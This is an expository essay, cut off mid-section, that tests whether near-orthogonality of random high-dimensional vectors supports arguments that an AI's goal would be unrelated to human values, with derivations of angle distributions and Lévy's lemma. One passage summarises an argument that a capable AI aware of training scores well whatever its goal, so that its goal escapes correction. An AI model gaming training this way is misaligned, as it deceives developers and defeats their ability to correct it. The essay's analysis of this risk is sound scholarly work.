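# Near-orthogonality of random goals in high dimensions: concentration of measure and what it implies about human values

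## Goals as vectors and the argument from near-orthogonality

In a space with many dimensions, two directions picked at random are almost always nearly perpendicular, or "nearly orthogonal." Several arguments about artificial intelligence (AI) rely on this fact or on a similar intuition. They represent a goal as a vector, which is a list of numbers, and human values as another vector. If nobody controls which goal an AI ends up with, the reasoning goes, its vector will point in a random direction. That direction will be nearly perpendicular to human values, so a powerful AI will pursue things almost unrelated to what people want. The near-orthogonality of random directions is an example of concentration of measure, the phenomenon that on many high-dimensional spaces, a function that changes slowly takes nearly the same value almost everywhere.

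Nobody disputes the theorems, but it is unclear whether high dimension alone makes a random goal nearly orthogonal to human values or whether that conclusion comes from an assumption about how goals arise. Answering this requires being careful about what the numbers in a goal vector represent.

### Writing a goal as a list of numbers

The most common way to represent a goal as a vector is to list n possible outcomes and give each outcome i a utility uᵢ, a number for how much the agent wants it. The agent then prefers gambles with higher expected utility, p₁u₁ + … + pₙuₙ, where pᵢ is the probability of outcome i. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that any agent whose preferences over gambles are complete and transitive, and meet two further consistency conditions, acts as though it assigned utilities to outcomes and ranked gambles this way.

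Different lists of utilities can express the same preferences. Adding 7 to every utility raises the expected utility of every gamble by 7, so the agent's choices stay the same. Multiplying every utility by 3 doesn't change them either, though multiplying by −3 would reverse the agent's preferences. In general, two lists u and v express the same goal exactly when v = au + b for some positive number a and constant b.

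*Geometry on the Utility Space* (Durand, Kloeckner and colleagues, 2015), a paper on voting theory, works out the shape that remains once this redundancy is removed. The first step, called centring, subtracts the average utility from every entry so that the entries sum to zero. The vector then lies in a flat space of n − 1 dimensions. The second step divides the vector by its length, which makes the new length 1 and places the goal at a point on the unit sphere in that space. With three outcomes the sphere is a circle, and with four it is an ordinary sphere. Total indifference has no place on the sphere, because centring turns it into a row of zeros, which has no direction.

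The other usual way to represent a goal as a vector starts from features of the world that an agent might value. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) write human value as a function of a finite list of features, which could be as abstract as happiness or as concrete as the number of cats. In the simplest case the function is a weighted sum, and the goal vector is the list of weights. In one of their examples, humans value 2a + b and the AI values a + 2b, where a and b are two features, so the vectors are (2, 1) and (1, 2). A list of weights has no additive constant to remove, so with d features the goals lie on a sphere in d dimensions.

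Here, g is the AI's goal vector, h is the human-value vector, and d, the nominal dimension, is the number of coordinates used to write a goal down.

### The cosine of two goals

We can compare two vectors, g and h, by multiplying their matching entries and adding up the products. The result is the inner product, g₁h₁ + g₂h₂ + … + g_d h_d. Dividing it by the product of the two lengths gives the cosine of the angle between the vectors, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular directions and −1 for opposite ones. For (2, 1) and (1, 2), the inner product is 4 and both lengths are √5, so the cosine is 0.8 and the angle is about 37 degrees.

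For utilities over outcomes the cosine has a familiar meaning. After centring, it equals

Σ(gᵢ − ḡ)(hᵢ − h̄) / √[Σ(gᵢ − ḡ)² · Σ(hᵢ − h̄)²],

where ḡ and h̄ are the averages. That is the ordinary correlation coefficient from statistics, with each outcome counted as one data point. Two goals are orthogonal when the outcomes that one agent likes more than average show no linear tendency to be outcomes that the other likes, or dislikes.

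A small example has five possible uses for an empty plot of land.

| Use of the plot | h | h centred | g | g centred | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 10 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| School | 8 | 3 | 0 | −3 | −9 |
| Park | 5 | 0 | 9 | 6 | 0 |
| Car park | 2 | −3 | 1 | −2 | 6 |
| Landfill | 0 | −5 | 2 | −1 | 5 |

The products sum to 2. The centred vectors have lengths √68 and √50, so the cosine of the angle between them is 2/√3400, or about 0.034. The angle is about 88 degrees, so the two goals are nearly orthogonal.

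Without centring, the cosine between two goals partly measures an arbitrary choice of zero. The raw columns give a cosine of 0.57, and adding 100 to every entry raises it to more than 0.99, although neither agent's preferences have changed. The near-zero value in the table comes from the choice of numbers, not from high dimension. Five outcomes leave only four dimensions after centring, and a random cosine in four dimensions is typically around a half in size.

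Durand and colleagues use the angle itself as the distance between two agents' preferences because, with four or more options, it is the only smooth distance (up to a change of units) that treats all options alike and whose shortest paths preserve agreement. If Alice's preferences move along such a path to Betty's, the two keep agreeing on whatever they agreed on at the start. Treating all options alike is an assumption that affects the result. The table counts a landfill and a hospital as one data point each, but someone who thought landfills far more likely to come up would weight the rows differently and get a different number. *The Axiom of Consent* (2026) makes the weighting explicit by defining the alignment of two objectives as their correlation under a declared probability measure over states.

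When goals are represented as weights on features, the cosine of two weight vectors matches the correlation of the resulting utilities only if the features are uncorrelated across outcomes and have equal variance. Suppose one agent cares only about health and another only about wealth. Their weight vectors, (1, 0) and (0, 1), are exactly perpendicular. But if health and wealth have a correlation of 0.9 across the available outcomes, the two agents' utilities do too, and in practice the agents will agree about most things.

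### The argument in five steps

With these definitions the argument from near-orthogonality can be set out in full.

1. Goals are vectors with many coordinates.
2. The goal of an AI is in effect a random draw from the set of such vectors.
3. In many dimensions, a random vector is nearly orthogonal to any fixed vector.
4. So the AI's goal is nearly unrelated to human values.
5. So if the AI optimizes its goal hard, almost nothing of human value remains.

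The theorems from high-dimensional geometry mainly concern step 3. The exact distribution of the angle between a random direction and a fixed one supports that step directly. Lévy's lemma extends the result from the cosine to any function that changes slowly as the goal changes, so one might try to apply it to step 5 by treating the amount of human value left over as such a function. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma bears on step 1 because it bounds the number of coordinates needed to roughly preserve the angles among a set of goals. Related results extend step 3 to many goals at once by showing how many pairwise nearly orthogonal directions a space can hold.

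No theorem supports step 2, which is a claim about how training produces goals. Step 4 mostly restates the geometry in words, and the restatement is sound for centred utilities. Step 5 requires an account of what happens when an agent maximizes one goal while another is only weakly correlated with it. In the example, the AI would build the park, which humans score at 5. That happens to be the average of their five scores, and it is tolerable because the average use of a plot of land is tolerable. If the list covered all possible arrangements of matter, the average entry would be worth roughly nothing to anybody. People who draw the grim conclusion have this second kind of list in mind.

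### Who makes the argument

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the clearest example of "orthogonal" used to describe where optimization ends up, in an essay from his series on otherness and control in the age of AGI. He is describing a lesson that readers take from Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who holds that human value is "fragile", meaning that a small mistake in specifying it destroys most of it. In Carlsmith's sketch, an AI has a utility function that is only slightly wrong. The wrong function correlates with the right one among familiar options, but extreme optimization searches a far larger space, where the correlation breaks down. The best outcome there by the wrong function has the same expected value under the right one as a random point. Intense optimization therefore seems likely to drive the universe in an "orthogonal and as-good-as-random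 direction".

Carlsmith calls this a "vibe" and says it isn't an airtight argument. He declines to judge whether value is fragile in this way, and notes that much more needs to be said about when and why the correlation fails. He also applies the reasoning to people. It sets no limit on how small a difference in values is enough, so the same problem would seem to arise between most humans, even between two utilitarians with slightly different ideas of pleasure. Randomness enters the reasoning only at the end, in the outcome; the goals aren't drawn at random, and the number of dimensions plays no part.

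A comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where much of this debate takes place, does use high dimension. The commenter, without necessarily endorsing the view, pictures the goals compatible with human life as a thin thread winding through an enormous high-dimensional manifold of possible goals. An AI starts with a useful goal, a jump in intelligence nudges that goal slightly, and almost any nudge with a component across the thread pushes it off. This sounds similar to the five-step argument but is different, because a slight nudge leaves the cosine with the original goal close to 1. The argument depends entirely on the thread being thin, and the commenter accepts that it fails if human values are "rather large and fuzzily full-dimensional".

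Another forum post tries to work out the geometry with numbers. It scores ten human preferences from −100 to 100, with cancer, hunger and nuclear war at −100, for example, and love and biodiversity at 100. If a programmer gets one sign wrong, the resulting point lies 200 units from the correct one, while the exact opposite of all ten preferences lies about 632 units away. Flipping a tenth of the values therefore covers almost a third of the maximum distance, which the writer finds alarming. But the cosine between the two points is still 0.8, since nine values have the same sign and one has the opposite sign. In general, flipping k of n equal values covers a share √(k/n) of the maximum distance and leaves a cosine of 1 − 2k/n. The square root makes a few errors look large, but the two points become orthogonal only when five of the ten values are flipped.

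The post also gives an example in which each value has an independent 2% chance of being flipped, so the chance that all ten are right is a little under 82%. With a thousand values, the chance that all are right falls to about two in a billion, but the cosine is almost certain to be within a couple of hundredths of 0.96. This random goal in a thousand dimensions is therefore almost certain to be nearly *parallel* to human values. Concentration of measure makes the cosine cluster around whatever value the random process implies.

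The writer's alarm still has some merit. Few people would accept a world in which everyone has cancer from birth just because the other nine items came out well. However, this shows that human value may not be a weighted sum, in which nine successes can offset one disaster, and the cosine between two goal vectors does not measure this.

The post's further claim that many political rivals are all near-opposites of one another ("proxi-antipodal", in the writer's coinage) is a geometrical mistake. If v₁, v₂ and v₃ are unit vectors, the squared length of their sum is 3 plus twice the sum of their pairwise cosines. This cannot be negative, so the average cosine is at least −1/2 in any number of dimensions, and three people cannot all be nearly opposite to each other. The writer was probably thinking of near-orthogonality, which can hold among hundreds of people given enough dimensions.

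Step 2, the random draw, is mostly defended without geometry. The forum post *Superintelligence's goals are likely to be random* argues from how training works. A sufficiently capable AI that knows it is in training will try to score well whatever its final goal, because a low score would lead the developers' training process to change it. An agent that wants paperclips then behaves the same as an agent that wants anything else, so training rewards capability but exerts no pressure on the content of the goal. This is a serious argument about control, but "random" here means that developers cannot choose the goal, and a footnote concedes that there may be a bias towards goals with short descriptions. The argument does not show that all directions are equally likely, and step 3 needs something close to that.

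Published papers contain pieces of the argument, but apparently none contains all five steps. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) calls the "argument from misalignment" one of the most common informal arguments for catastrophe from AI goals. It collects several definitions of misalignment, such as goals that are undesirable from a human perspective, but none involves an angle. *Convergence dynamics of Agent-to-Agent Interactions with Misaligned objectives* (2025) measures misalignment by the angle between two objective vectors and shows that each agent's remaining error, adjusted for the vectors' lengths, never falls as the angle grows. But its objectives are given and fixed. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), the reward is also a vector, and tilting it only slightly towards an instrumental goal (something worth having only as a means) produces severe misalignment.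 If that is right, a bad outcome doesn't require near-orthogonality, since it can occur even when the cosine is close to 1.

The closest formal treatment is probably by Cross and colleagues. They prove that in a bounded continuous world, for any test of agreement with human value, however strict, some AI value function passes it and has its maximum exactly where human value is lowest. The result establishes only that such a function exists. They note that estimating the probability of catastrophe would require a prior distribution over the value functions that training might produce, which their setup lacks. Step 2 would have to supply such a prior. For now the argument from near-orthogonality remains mostly informal, with the steps before and after its theorem resting on intuition.

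### Three things called orthogonality

The *orthogonality thesis*, a standard premise in AI safety due to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible in an agent. It does not compare one goal with another, but its name is easy to hear as a claim that goals are perpendicular, which may explain part of the argument's appeal. Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* defends a restricted form of the thesis: highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, provided that the goal is not too complex and does not refer to the agent's own intelligence. Armstrong adds that the methods actual designers use will probably focus on a narrow target in the space of goals, which is close to the opposite of a random draw.

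The forum post *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that people defend this modest claim about possibility but then rely on a much stronger one, that you can't infer anything about an agent's motivation from its intelligence and that a randomly sampled superintelligence would almost certainly be incompatible with human life. As an example, it quotes Robert Miles, who is known for his videos on AI safety. He asks why anyone should expect to hit the target without a specific reason to think that the sampling comes from a tiny part of an enormous space. In a poll reported in the post, 14 of 16 respondents said the thesis implies an extremely weak relationship between intelligence and goals, or none. In a second poll with different wording, 10 of 13 chose options about possibility. The samples are tiny, and the post acknowledges that the wording and an early comment may have swayed the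 answers, so the polls show only that there is some confusion about the thesis.

Technical papers sometimes mix the senses too. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) compares a person's preferences with those of an AI agent by shifting and rescaling both utility vectors and measuring the distance between them, which is geometry in the sense used above. It also requires its measures of alignment and capability to be "orthogonal", meaning that they can occur in any combination.

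Orthogonality does not imply statistical independence, which means that learning one random quantity leaves the probabilities for the other unchanged. *Navigational Thinking as an Emerging Paradigm of Computer Science* (2026) correctly states that random high-dimensional vectors are nearly orthogonal, but wrongly concludes that people "expect correlation where the geometry guarantees independence". For example, if humans score five outcomes −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and an AI's utility for each is the square of the human score, the AI's utilities are 4, 1, 0, 1 and 4. Subtracting their mean, 2, gives the vector (2, −1, −2, −1, 2), whose inner product with the human vector is −4 + 1 + 0 − 1 + 4 = 0. The two goals are exactly orthogonal, yet the human scores completely determine the AI's utilities, which are equally high for the outcomes people rate best and worst.

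In high dimensions, two independent draws are nearly orthogonal if their distribution favours no direction, but independence alone is not enough. For example, the value vectors of two strangers picked at random from the same town are independent draws, but both strangers very likely prefer health to sickness and peace to war, so the cosine between their vectors may well be high. Independence is also not enough when one of the vectors is an AI's goal.

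### Whether goals have directions at all

A more basic doubt is whether spatial words belong in this discussion. *Proposal*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues against using "distance", "direction" and "dimension" for ideas that have no such properties, because the words bring in unchecked intuitions about physical space. The author tried avoiding them for about a week and found that "orthogonal" had usually meant "uncorrelated" or "unrelated". One commenter applies the complaint to the orthogonality thesis, arguing that intelligence comes in amounts, but goals are not ordered and cannot be plotted on a vector.

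Another commenter replied that agreement can still be measured by having two agents each rank all possible states of the world and computing the correlation between their rankings. The objector accepted this as one way to do it but pointed out that rankings ignore how strongly an agent cares. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities do measure strength of preference, and the sphere that Durand and colleagues describe has a distance defined on it, so the objection has an answer for agents whose preferences over gambles are consistent. It still has some force for other agents. Armstrong observes that many designs, including neural networks, are not based on a utility function, and neither are humans. A goal vector for such a system is a summary that an observer fits to its behaviour, using outcomes or features the observer chose.

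## The angle between two random directions

Step 3 of the argument is a claim about probability, so it needs a rule for drawing goals. The standard theorems assume an isotropic draw, meaning that every direction is equally likely. One way to make such a draw is to take d independent numbers from the standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1), treat them as a vector, and divide it by its length. The joint probability density of the d numbers depends only on the vector's length, so all directions are equally likely. *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (Cai, Fan and Jiang, 2013) and the graduate textbook *High-Dimensional Probability* (Vershynin, 2025) both use this method.

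### The mean and variance of the cosine

Let h be the human-value vector, scaled to length 1, and let g be a random goal on the unit sphere. Since both vectors have length 1, the cosine of the angle between them, t, is their inner product.

Rotating g and h together doesn't change the angle between them, and an isotropic draw is still isotropic after rotation. So we can rotate both until h = (1, 0, …, 0). Their inner product t is then g₁, the first coordinate of a random point on the sphere.

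The mean of that coordinate is 0, because g and −g are equally likely. Its variance follows from the length of g. The squared coordinates sum to 1:

g₁² + g₂² + … + g_d² = 1.

No axis is special, so all d squared coordinates have the same average. These averages sum to 1, so each is 1/d. The average of t² is therefore 1/d, and because t has mean 0, its variance is also 1/d and its standard deviation is 1/√d. The blog post *Why are two random vectors near orthogonal in high dimensions?* describes this as a budget of 1 that the coordinates share, so that each gets less as their number grows. These values are exact in every dimension, including two and three.

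The derivation requires only that h is fixed. All the randomness is in g, so human values can be arbitrarily intricate or lopsided. For the same reason, the result contains no information about human values in particular. The same derivation would work if h were the goal of a rival AI or a desire for as many paperclips as possible.

The variance alone implies a weak form of near-orthogonality. By Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any random quantity with a finite variance, the probability that the cosine exceeds ε in absolute value is at most 1/(dε²). For ε = 0.1, this bound is 10% in a thousand dimensions and 1% in ten thousand. The true probabilities are far smaller, and calculating them requires the full distribution of t.

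### The shape of the distribution

If h points to the north pole of the sphere, goals orthogonal to h lie on the equator, and goals with cosine t lie on a circle of latitude at height t. In d dimensions this "circle" is a sphere with one dimension fewer and a radius of √(1 − t²). The lecture notes *High-Dimensional Measures and Geometry* (Andrews, 2010) cut the sphere in the same way to measure the area of a polar cap.

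The area of such a slice grows as its radius to the power d − 2, so it is proportional to (1 − t²)^((d−2)/2). To get a probability we need a thin band between heights t and t + dt, and the surface of the sphere slopes, so the band is wider than dt. Its width along the surface is dt/√(1 − t²). Multiplying the two gives the density of the cosine,

f(t) = C · (1 − t²)^((d−3)/2), for t between −1 and 1.

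The constant C makes the total probability 1. It equals Γ(d/2) / [√π · Γ((d−1)/2)], where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. Cai and colleagues state this density for the cosine between two random points on the sphere. The same density applies to one random point and one fixed point, because it doesn't depend on where the fixed point lies.

A slice at height 0.1 has a radius of √0.99, or about 0.995, only half a percent less than the equator's. In three dimensions the difference is negligible. In a thousand dimensions the slice's area is 0.995⁹⁹⁸ times the equator's, which is less than 1%. In ten thousand dimensions the ratio is about 10⁻²². The small reduction in radius compounds over so many dimensions that almost all of the sphere's area is near the equator.

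The density of the cosine peaks at 0 only in four or more dimensions. In a plane, every angle is equally likely, so a random direction is as likely to be nearly parallel or opposite to h as nearly perpendicular to it. The exponent is −1/2, and the density is highest near 1 and −1 because the cosine changes slowly with the angle there. In three dimensions, the exponent is 0 and every cosine from −1 to 1 is equally likely. The slices shrink towards the poles, but the surface slopes more there, and the two effects cancel exactly.

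The earlier example with five uses for a plot of land is four-dimensional, so the density of the cosine is (2/π)·√(1 − t²), a flattened semicircle. The cosine in that example was 0.034, and two directions drawn uniformly at random would have a cosine that close to zero only about 4% of the time.

The square of the cosine has a Beta distribution, a standard family of distributions on the interval from 0 to 1, with parameters 1/2 and (d − 1)/2. Its mean is 1/d, which agrees with the variance found above. In the recipe with normal numbers, the squared cosine is the first number squared, divided by the sum of all d squares, and such a ratio always follows a Beta distribution. Frankl and Maehara (1990) use this fact in *Some Geometric Applications of the Beta Distribution* to treat the more general angle between a line and a random subspace. Exact probabilities for the cosine are easy to compute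 with the Beta functions built into statistical software.

For large d, the normal distribution is a convenient approximation to the distribution of the cosine t. The rescaled cosine x = √d · t, measured in standard deviations, has a density proportional to (1 − x²/d)^((d−3)/2), which approaches the bell curve e^(−x²/2) as d grows. The way g is drawn explains why. The cosine is the first normal number divided by the length of the vector of all d normal numbers. That length is very close to √d, because its square is a sum of d terms that each average 1, so √d · t is approximately a standard normal number. Vershynin proves that the error in the cumulative probabilities goes to zero as d grows.

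Cai and colleagues find that the rescaled angle is already very close to normally distributed in five dimensions. They also ran 200 simulations of 50 random vectors in 30 dimensions, and the pairwise angles followed the normal curve closely. So for most purposes we can use the normal approximation, in which about 68% of pairs of random goals have a cosine within 1/√d of zero, and about 95% within 2/√d.

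This rule is less accurate for very unlikely cosines. In 100 dimensions, a cosine above 0.5 is more than five standard deviations from the mean. The normal curve gives this a probability of 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, almost six times the exact value of 5.1 × 10⁻⁸. The curve overstates the far tail because it extends forever, while a cosine cannot exceed 1.

### How often the cosine exceeds 0.1

The table gives the standard deviation of the cosine and the exact probability, found by integrating the density, that its absolute value exceeds 0.1. The last column gives a bound that often appears in informal accounts, 2·exp(−dε²/2), with ε = 0.1.

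| Dimension d | Standard deviation | Exact chance | Common bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.577 | 0.900 | 1.97 |
| 10 | 0.316 | 0.770 | 1.90 |
| 100 | 0.100 | 0.320 | 1.21 |
| 1,000 | 0.0316 | 0.00154 | 0.0135 |
| 10,000 | 0.0100 | 1.2 × 10⁻²³ | 3.9 × 10⁻²² |

The typical size of the cosine falls slowly, as 1/√d, so halving it takes four times as many dimensions. The chance of exceeding a *fixed* threshold barely changes at first, then falls very quickly. At 100 dimensions, which many people would already call high-dimensional, almost a third of pairs of random goals have a cosine above 0.1 in absolute value. At 10,000 dimensions, we would essentially never see such a pair.

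Whether a goal counts as nearly orthogonal depends on the threshold ε as much as on the dimension d. If we tighten the threshold from 0.1 to 0.01, about 32% of random goals fail to meet it even at 10,000 dimensions, the same share as at 100 dimensions with the looser threshold. For any fixed ε, almost all directions are nearly perpendicular once d is well above 1/ε².

The common bound on the probability that the cosine exceeds 0.1 in absolute value is correct but loose. Below 139 dimensions it is greater than 1 and therefore uninformative. It is about nine times the true probability at 1,000 dimensions and about 32 times at 10,000. About 660 dimensions are enough to keep the probability to at most 1%, but the bound only guarantees this from 1,060.

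Vershynin's proof of a bound of this type makes it possible to see where the slack comes from. Write the cosine as g₁/√(g₁² + R²), where g₁ is now the first normal number before any scaling and R is the length of the vector formed by the other d − 1 numbers. The cosine is at least ε exactly when g₁ is at least sR, with s = ε/√(1 − ε²). Hold R fixed for a moment. A standard normal number exceeds u with probability at most exp(−u²/2), so the chance in question is at most exp(−s²R²/2). Now average over R. Since R² is a sum of d − 1 independent squares, the average splits into d − 1 identical factors, each equal to 1/√(1 + s²). Their product is

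(1 + s²)^(−(d−1)/2) = (1 − ε²)^((d−1)/2),

which is roughly exp(−dε²/2) for small ε. This covers one direction only, and the negative side doubles it.

Most of the slack comes from bounding the normal tail by exp(−u²/2). For large u, the true tail is smaller than this bound by a factor of about u√(2π). In 10,000 dimensions, a cosine of 0.1 corresponds to u of about 10, so this step alone makes the bound about 25 times larger than it needs to be.

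Cai and colleagues give another inequality, which they describe as more precise than the general ones. By their inequality, the probability that the angle differs from 90 degrees by ε radians or more is at most K√d · (cos ε)^(d−2), where K is a constant that they leave unspecified. Their proof works with K of about 1.25. With that value, the bound for a cosine beyond 0.1 in a thousand dimensions is 0.26, far worse than the 0.0135 in the table. Their bound falls at a faster exponential rate as d grows, but for a deviation this small, that makes up for the extra √d only when there are hundreds of thousands of dimensions.

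For a goal with millions of independent coordinates, the choice between the bounds and the exact distribution matters little, because the chance of substantial alignment is negligible even by the bounds, which overestimate it. The difference matters a great deal for a goal with a few hundred coordinates, so the exact distribution is the better choice there.

The extremely small probabilities also depend on the draw being isotropic in the full sense, with every direction equally likely. Vershynin uses the word for a weaker property, that a random vector has the same average squared component along every direction. Suppose an AI cares about exactly one of d features, each equally likely to be chosen. After rescaling, this draw is isotropic in the weaker sense, and its mean squared cosine with h is still exactly 1/d. But if h also puts all its weight on one feature, the cosine is 1 with probability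 1/d and 0 otherwise. At 10,000 dimensions, the chance of exceeding 0.1 is then one in 10,000, compared with 10⁻²³ when every direction is equally likely.

Data can also contradict full isotropy. Cai and colleagues propose a test that rejects it when the smallest angle in a sample is too small. In simulations with five dimensions, the test rejected isotropy in about 90% of samples whose coordinates were uniform between 0 and 1, and so never negative. When the coordinates were uniform between −1 and 1, it rejected only about 7%, barely more than the 5% expected by chance. So the test can catch a strong lean in one direction but may well miss subtler departures. Applying it to goals would require a sample of goals, which the argument from near-orthogonality doesn't provide.

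### Positive and negative cosines

The cosine between a random goal and human values is nonzero with probability 1, although informal versions of the argument tend to describe such a goal as having nothing to do with them. The density of t is symmetric about zero in any number of dimensions, so half of all random goals have a positive cosine and half have a negative one.

When a random goal has a positive cosine with human values, the cosine is usually small. It averages about 0.8/√d, which is 0.08 in 100 dimensions and 0.008 in 10,000. If the goals are utilities over outcomes, such a goal has a slight tendency to rate highly what humans rate highly. The distribution of the angle doesn't determine whether that tendency is worth anything once a powerful agent optimizes the goal.

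Cai and colleagues note that the distribution of angles stays the same if we replace each angle by 180 degrees minus that angle. A goal with a cosine above 0.5 is therefore exactly as likely as one with a cosine below −0.5. The probability of each is about 6% in 10 dimensions and about 1 in 20 million in 100 dimensions.

If the geometry makes an AI unlikely to share human values by luck, it makes the AI equally unlikely to want the reverse by luck. An isotropic draw almost never produces an AI that values suffering as strongly as people disvalue it. Any argument that such a draw would lead to disaster therefore has to explain why a goal nearly indifferent to human values would be so destructive.

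This symmetry requires only that g and −g be equally likely, which is a much weaker condition than isotropy. A distribution can strongly favour some directions and still meet this condition, as long as it favours their opposites equally. Large cosines might then be common, but positive and negative ones would still be equally likely.

Real ways of producing goals could easily upset the balance between g and −g. Training that pushes a system even slightly towards what people want makes g more likely than −g whenever g is closer to h. Mistakes can upset the balance in the other direction. One misplaced minus sign in the code can reverse an entire utility function, which gives a goal whose cosine with the intended one is exactly −1. An isotropic draw has probability zero of producing that result.

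## Lévy's lemma and what it says about a random goal

The exact distribution in the previous section covers only one property of a random goal, its cosine with h. People who worry about AI goals mostly care about other properties, such as how much human value would remain if a powerful AI pursued g. Lévy's lemma covers a large class of properties. On a high-dimensional sphere, any function that changes slowly as g moves has nearly the same value at almost every point.

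### The statement

Let f be a function that assigns a number to every goal on the unit sphere. It is Lipschitz with constant L if its values at any two goals differ by at most L times the angle between those goals in radians. A median of f is a number M such that at least half of all goals have f ≤ M and at least half have f ≥ M.

Guillaume Aubrun and Stanisław Szarek give the lemma in *Metric Entropy and Concentration of Measure in Classical Spaces*, a chapter of their textbook *Alice and Bob Meet Banach*. For an isotropic goal g in d > 2 dimensions, and any t > 0,

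P(|f(g) − M| > t) ≤ exp(−dt²/2L²).

The left side is the probability that f differs from its median by more than t. The bound depends on the dimension and the steepness only through d/L², so a function with L = 10 in 10,000 dimensions has the same bound as one with L = 1 in 100 dimensions. With L = 1 and 10,000 dimensions, f is within 0.03 of its median for about 99% of goals, even though its values could span an interval of length π.

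Other authors use different constants. Aubrun, Jenkinson and Szarek (2024), in *Optimal Constants in Concentration Inequalities on the Sphere*, quote an influential 1986 version by Vitali Milman and Gideon Schechtman, which uses d − 2 in place of d and a factor of about 1.25 for deviations in both directions. Ledoux, in *The concentration of measure phenomenon*, uses d − 2 and a factor of 2. For L = 1, t = 0.1 and a thousand dimensions, the three bounds are 0.0067, 0.0085 and 0.0136, so the choice rarely matters.

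The textbook left open whether the same bound holds with the mean in place of the median, and Aubrun and colleagues have since proved that it does. Even without that result, integrating the bound on deviations to one side of the median shows that the mean and median differ by at most about 0.63L/√d.

### What the lemma adds to near-orthogonality

Near-orthogonality is the special case in which f(g) is the inner product of g with h. Turning g through some angle changes the inner product by at most that angle, so L = 1. The median is 0 by symmetry. The lemma then bounds the probability that the cosine exceeds ε in absolute value by exp(−dε²/2), which is half the "common bound" in the earlier table. The exact distribution is more precise still, so we don't need the lemma for the cosine itself.

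Lévy's lemma is useful for functions whose distribution we can't calculate. Suppose each of 8 billion people has their own value vector, and let f(g) be the highest cosine that g has with any of them. Turning g changes each cosine by at most the angle turned, so the highest one also changes by at most that angle, and L is again 1. In 10,000 dimensions, f(g) is therefore within 0.03 of its median for about 99% of random goals.

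Finding that median takes a separate calculation. If everyone has identical values, it is 0. If people differ, it could be higher, but summing the one-sided bound, ½exp(−dε²/2), over 8 billion people shows that it can't exceed about 0.07. So in this case, a random goal is almost certainly far from everyone's values, however diverse people are.

A weaker conclusion also holds under a looser condition than the lemma's. Klartag (2025), in *Isoperimetric inequalities in high-dimensional convex sets*, notes that a function usually only needs to be "Lipschitz on average". By the Poincaré inequality, the variance of a smooth function on the sphere is at most its average squared slope divided by d − 1. Only multiples of the cosine with a fixed vector, plus a constant, reach this limit. The cosine with h therefore has the largest variance possible for its average squared slope.

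### Why it is true

The proof uses the spherical isoperimetric inequality. Among all sets of goals with the same area, a round cap grows the least when we add every goal within an angle ε of the set. *Extremal Lipschitz functions in the deviation inequalities from the mean* (2012) credits this result to Paul Lévy and Erhard Schmidt.

A hemisphere is a cap with half the sphere's area. If we widen it by an angle ε, it leaves out only the goals whose cosine with the opposite pole is more than sin ε. These make up at most ½exp(−dε²/2) of the sphere. In a thousand dimensions, widening a hemisphere by 0.1 radians (less than six degrees) leaves out less than 0.1% of all goals.

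Let A be the set of goals with f ≤ M. It covers at least half the sphere, so widening it by a given angle leaves out no more of the sphere than widening a hemisphere by the same angle would, even if A consists of many scattered pieces. Every goal within an angle t/L of A has f ≤ M + t, so all goals with f > M + t lie in the small part left out when A is widened by t/L. The same argument for the goals with f ≥ M bounds the probability that f < M − t, and adding the two bounds gives the lemma.

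Aubrun and colleagues prove the hemisphere bound by showing that if the inequality holds in d dimensions, it also holds in d + 2, and then checking three and four dimensions directly. In two dimensions the inequality fails for ε between about 61 and 68 degrees, so the lemma requires d > 2.

Aubrun and Szarek know of no simple proof of the isoperimetric inequality, but their chapter includes a short proof of a slightly weaker result. If two sets of goals are separated by an angle of at least ε, where ε is at most 90 degrees, joining every point of each set to the centre of the sphere makes two solid cones. Each cone fills the same fraction of the ball's volume as its set covers of the sphere's area. The midpoint between a point in one cone and a point in the other is at most cos(ε/2) from the centre, because vectors at an angle partly cancel when we average them. All these midpoints therefore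 fit in a ball with cos(ε/2)^d times the original volume.

But the Brunn–Minkowski inequality, a standard theorem about volumes, implies that the volume of the halfway points is at least the geometric mean of the two cones' volumes. So the product of the two sets' shares of the sphere is at most cos(ε/2)^(2d), which is at most exp(−dε²/4). In a thousand dimensions, two sets of goals 0.2 radians apart can't both contain more than 0.7% of the sphere.

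### History and other distributions

Ledoux traces the first observation of this kind to Émile Borel in 1914. Borel noticed that most of a high-dimensional cube lies relatively close to the flat slice through its centre at right angles to the main diagonal. This is a geometric form of the law of large numbers. Ledoux dates Lévy's inequality for functions on the sphere to 1919 and Schmidt's work on the isoperimetric inequality to 1948.

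The inequality became a general tool around 1970, when Milman used it in a new proof of Dvoretzky's theorem, which states that every convex body of high enough dimension has a many-dimensional slice that is nearly an ellipsoid. Milman chose the slice at random. The distance the body extends is nearly the same in most directions, so most slices of the right dimension are nearly round. Boucheron, Lugosi and Massart (2012), like Ledoux, call this proof the "real birth" of measure concentration.

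Mathematicians have proved similar inequalities for many other distributions. The best-known case is the Gaussian, the distribution of the vector of normal numbers from which we drew g. Christer Borell, and separately Vladimir Sudakov and Boris Tsirelson, solved its isoperimetric problem in the 1970s. The Gaussian bound is exp(−t²/2L²). It doesn't depend on d, which appears only when we scale the vector to length 1.

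Aubrun and Szarek's chapter also lists inequalities for strings of pluses and minuses, points in a solid cube, rotations, and subspaces of a given dimension. Some require extra conditions. For example, the inequality for deviations from the mean on strings of pluses and minuses with ordinary straight-line distance covers only convex functions. A result like Lévy's lemma can hold for a goal distribution that isn't isotropic, but it doesn't hold for every distribution. If goals fall into two distant clusters, the distance to one cluster is a Lipschitz function with two very different typical values.

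### The median problem

To apply the lemma to AI, we describe each option by a list x of feature values. Humans value the option at h·x, and the AI values it at g·x. The AI picks the option that maximizes g·x, and we write F(g) for the human value h·x of that option. The last step of the argument from near-orthogonality is the claim that almost nothing of human value remains, which means that F(g) is close to zero or negative for almost all g.

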